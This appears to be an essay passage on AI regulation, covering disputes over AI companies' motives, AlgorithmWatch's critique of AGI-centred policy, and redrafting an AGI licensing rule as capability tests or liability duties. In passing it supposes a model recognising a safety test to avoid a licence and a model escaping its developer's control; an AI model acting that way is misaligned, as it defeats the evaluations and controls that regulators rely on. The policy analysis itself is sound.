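When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to the antitrust exemption the companies wanted, which he said would let them form a cartel, and to an approval process that would replace product liability. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic"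 (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

O'Sullivan and Sacks both think the companies issue their warnings out of self-interest, but O'Sullivan argues that the warnings help them avoid regulation, while Sacks argues that they lead to too much of it. Both could be partly right if the companies want rules that restrict newcomers more than themselves. But a theory of the companies' motives that fits both outcomes is nearly impossible to refute, and it gives governments no basis for deciding what to do. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before deploying it, whereas Sacks opposes requiring such approval and would rely on product liability.

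It is more useful for officials to ask which companies a proposed rule covers, who checks compliance, and whether the rule could stop the company that suggested it. Amodei's proposal exempts smaller developers and could stop Anthropic's own training, so it looks less like regulatory capture than Sacks claims. Capture becomes a danger again if the regulated companies write the tests. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*. He thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

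By the end of November the heads of several rival companies wanted rules. VandeHei and Allen reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had said there was "no path forward without regulation". Their support doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because established companies share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Sacks also has interests as a venture capitalist, since such investors often profit from start-ups that would rather not pay for audits.

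### What silence would change

If critics stopped discussing AGI, the companies would keep discussing it, and only they would be explaining what it means and why anyone should want it. OpenAI named AGI as its mission in 2018, nearly five years before the pause letter. This is a good reason not to drop the subject, but critics needn't use the companies' term. For instance, they can object to a plan to automate AI research by describing the plan.

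Officials also cannot prepare for something they refuse to discuss. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published *We Must Act Now*, which urged governments to prepare for an economic change that might be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution (CMS, 2026). A finance ministry that took this seriously might work out how much of its revenue comes from taxes on wages, and what would replace it if companies needed far fewer workers. That calculation takes months, and starting it after the jobs had gone would be too late. The ministry could do it without believing that AGI is certain, or even using the term.

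The critics' suspicions about motive are weaker than they seem, because a self-interested claim can be true. A dentist earns money by filling a cavity she found, and the patient can ask to see the X-ray or get a second opinion. A company's financial interest is a good reason to give its unsupported word less weight and to ask for independent tests, but it is not evidence that the company's claims are false. Clark and Schmidt signed *We Must Act Now*, which is a reason to check its claims with economists who own no AI shares, not to assume that the labour market is safe.

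Many people who warn about AGI also have little financial interest in promoting it. The Express Tribune's *AI's superintelligence dilemma grows* (2025) reports that more than 700 people, including scientists, political figures and celebrities, backed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a different letter, which asked the European Commission to make full use of its AI Act powers over the models with the greatest systemic risk. Someone trying to help AI companies avoid oversight would be unlikely to make that request.

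O'Sullivan answers that fear of superintelligence spread because effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, had money and placed its supporters in government. People can have careers, grants and reputations at stake without owning shares. But so can academics and campaigners who work on present harms, and disqualifying everyone with a stake would leave very few people to ask.

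### AlgorithmWatch's middle position

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, takes a position between these two groups. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes short-term and long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. They object to making AGI the centre of the debate and identify three weaknesses in the thinking behind that focus.

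One is technological determinism, in which people begin by assuming that AGI might arrive and end up treating its arrival as a fact to which every policy has to adapt. Altman encouraged this when he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". A government that accepts that AGI will arrive asks how to make it safe, but not whether it wants AGI or who should control it.

Another problem is false precision. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a coin lands heads from thousands of tosses, but has no comparable record of civilisations building AGI, so a figure such as 10 per cent is an expert's opinion expressed as a number. Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that forecasters neglect dangers that are hard to model. They describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with a threat to its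 existence. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI, though they admit that the suspected bias needs empirical research.

The last is an illusion of neutrality. A policy against extinction looks apolitical because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad. But when a small probability of extinction is multiplied by trillions of future lives, the result outweighs any violation of a living person's rights. Müller and Spielkamp see this calculation as a hidden moral choice, because many people think that some rights should not be weighed this way at all.

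From this they conclude that people doing the two kinds of work cannot really cooperate while longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, determines the priorities. The criticism is fair when applied to strict longtermists, but few of the regulators and researchers who worry about AGI need to be longtermists, since a risk to people alive today matters on almost any moral view. Bengio and Russell's letter also shows that some people who fear catastrophe will campaign for the enforcement of existing law.

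Instead of AGI, AlgorithmWatch focuses on fairly practical work, such as developing assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigating the conditions of people who train AI. During regional elections in Germany, it found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. Müller and Spielkamp are also willing to use forecasting methods, as long as the numbers don't replace considerations of justice and autonomy. They say much less about what a government should do if a model escapes its developer's control, so their approach also needs rules for that case.

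### Rewriting a rule about AGI

Suppose a legislature passes a rule that says "No company may release an artificial general intelligence without a licence," and copies its definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter. An agency then tests a model in 1,000 occupations and finds that it outperforms the typical worker in 600 of them, which account for 45 per cent of all wages. The model outperforms humans at most work if the agency counts occupations, but not if it counts wages. The company's lawyers will prefer to count wages, and the charter's wording doesn't make clear which measure to use.

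The profit test would be worse, because a model that its developer keeps in-house earns nothing from customers. Such a model would never count as AGI under this test, even if it could break into any network in the world.

The legislature could instead write a rule about a measured capability. A company would need a licence to release a model, or to use it internally, if the model can break into a standard test network in at least 5 per cent of attempts with its safeguards switched off. The tester has to decide how many attempts to make. If the true rate is exactly 5 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no break-in in *n* attempts is 0.95 raised to the power *n*. After 20 attempts that chance is still 36 per cent, so a dangerous model could easily look harmless. It takes 59 attempts to bring the chance below 5 per cent. Officials can argue about whether 59 is enough,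 which is much more useful than arguing about whether the model is "general".

Under a rule about effects, by contrast, a developer whose model entered a computer system without the owner's permission would have to report the break-in within three days, pay for the damage, and stop using the model until an independent tester confirmed that the fault was gone. The EU will apply a broader rule of this kind from 9 December 2026. Constantin explains that it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

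| Version of the rule | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for "AGI" | Could cover abilities that nobody has thought to list | No clear trigger, and companies can dispute the definition |
| Licence for a measured capability | A test that outsiders can repeat, before anyone is hurt | Misses abilities outside the test, and developers can train models to pass |
| Duties after a harmful effect | Covers failures that no test predicted | Comes after the damage, which may be impossible to repair |

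Both rewritten rules avoid most of the problems raised in the legitimation argument, because they don't imply that AGI is coming or let OpenAI decide when it has arrived. They also apply to a narrow hacking program that nobody would call AGI, which is an improvement if the legislature is worried about hacking.

These rules also miss some risks. A model that is bad at hacking would need no licence, even if it were extremely good at manipulating people. A model that recognised the test might also avoid needing a licence. Some concerns that people express with the word "AGI" are about society as a whole. A company could comply with the hacking rule and compensate every victim while its models replaced half the workforce, and neither rule would give the public any say in that. To address job losses, a legislature would need a further rule that measures them, perhaps one requiring large employers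 to report how many jobs they have cut after adopting AI.

The legislature could cover dangers nobody has listed yet by letting the agency add new capabilities to the licensing rule. Before adding one, the agency would have to publish its evidence, propose a test and hear objections. This would restore some of the original rule's flexibility, but the agency would have to specify the danger each time.
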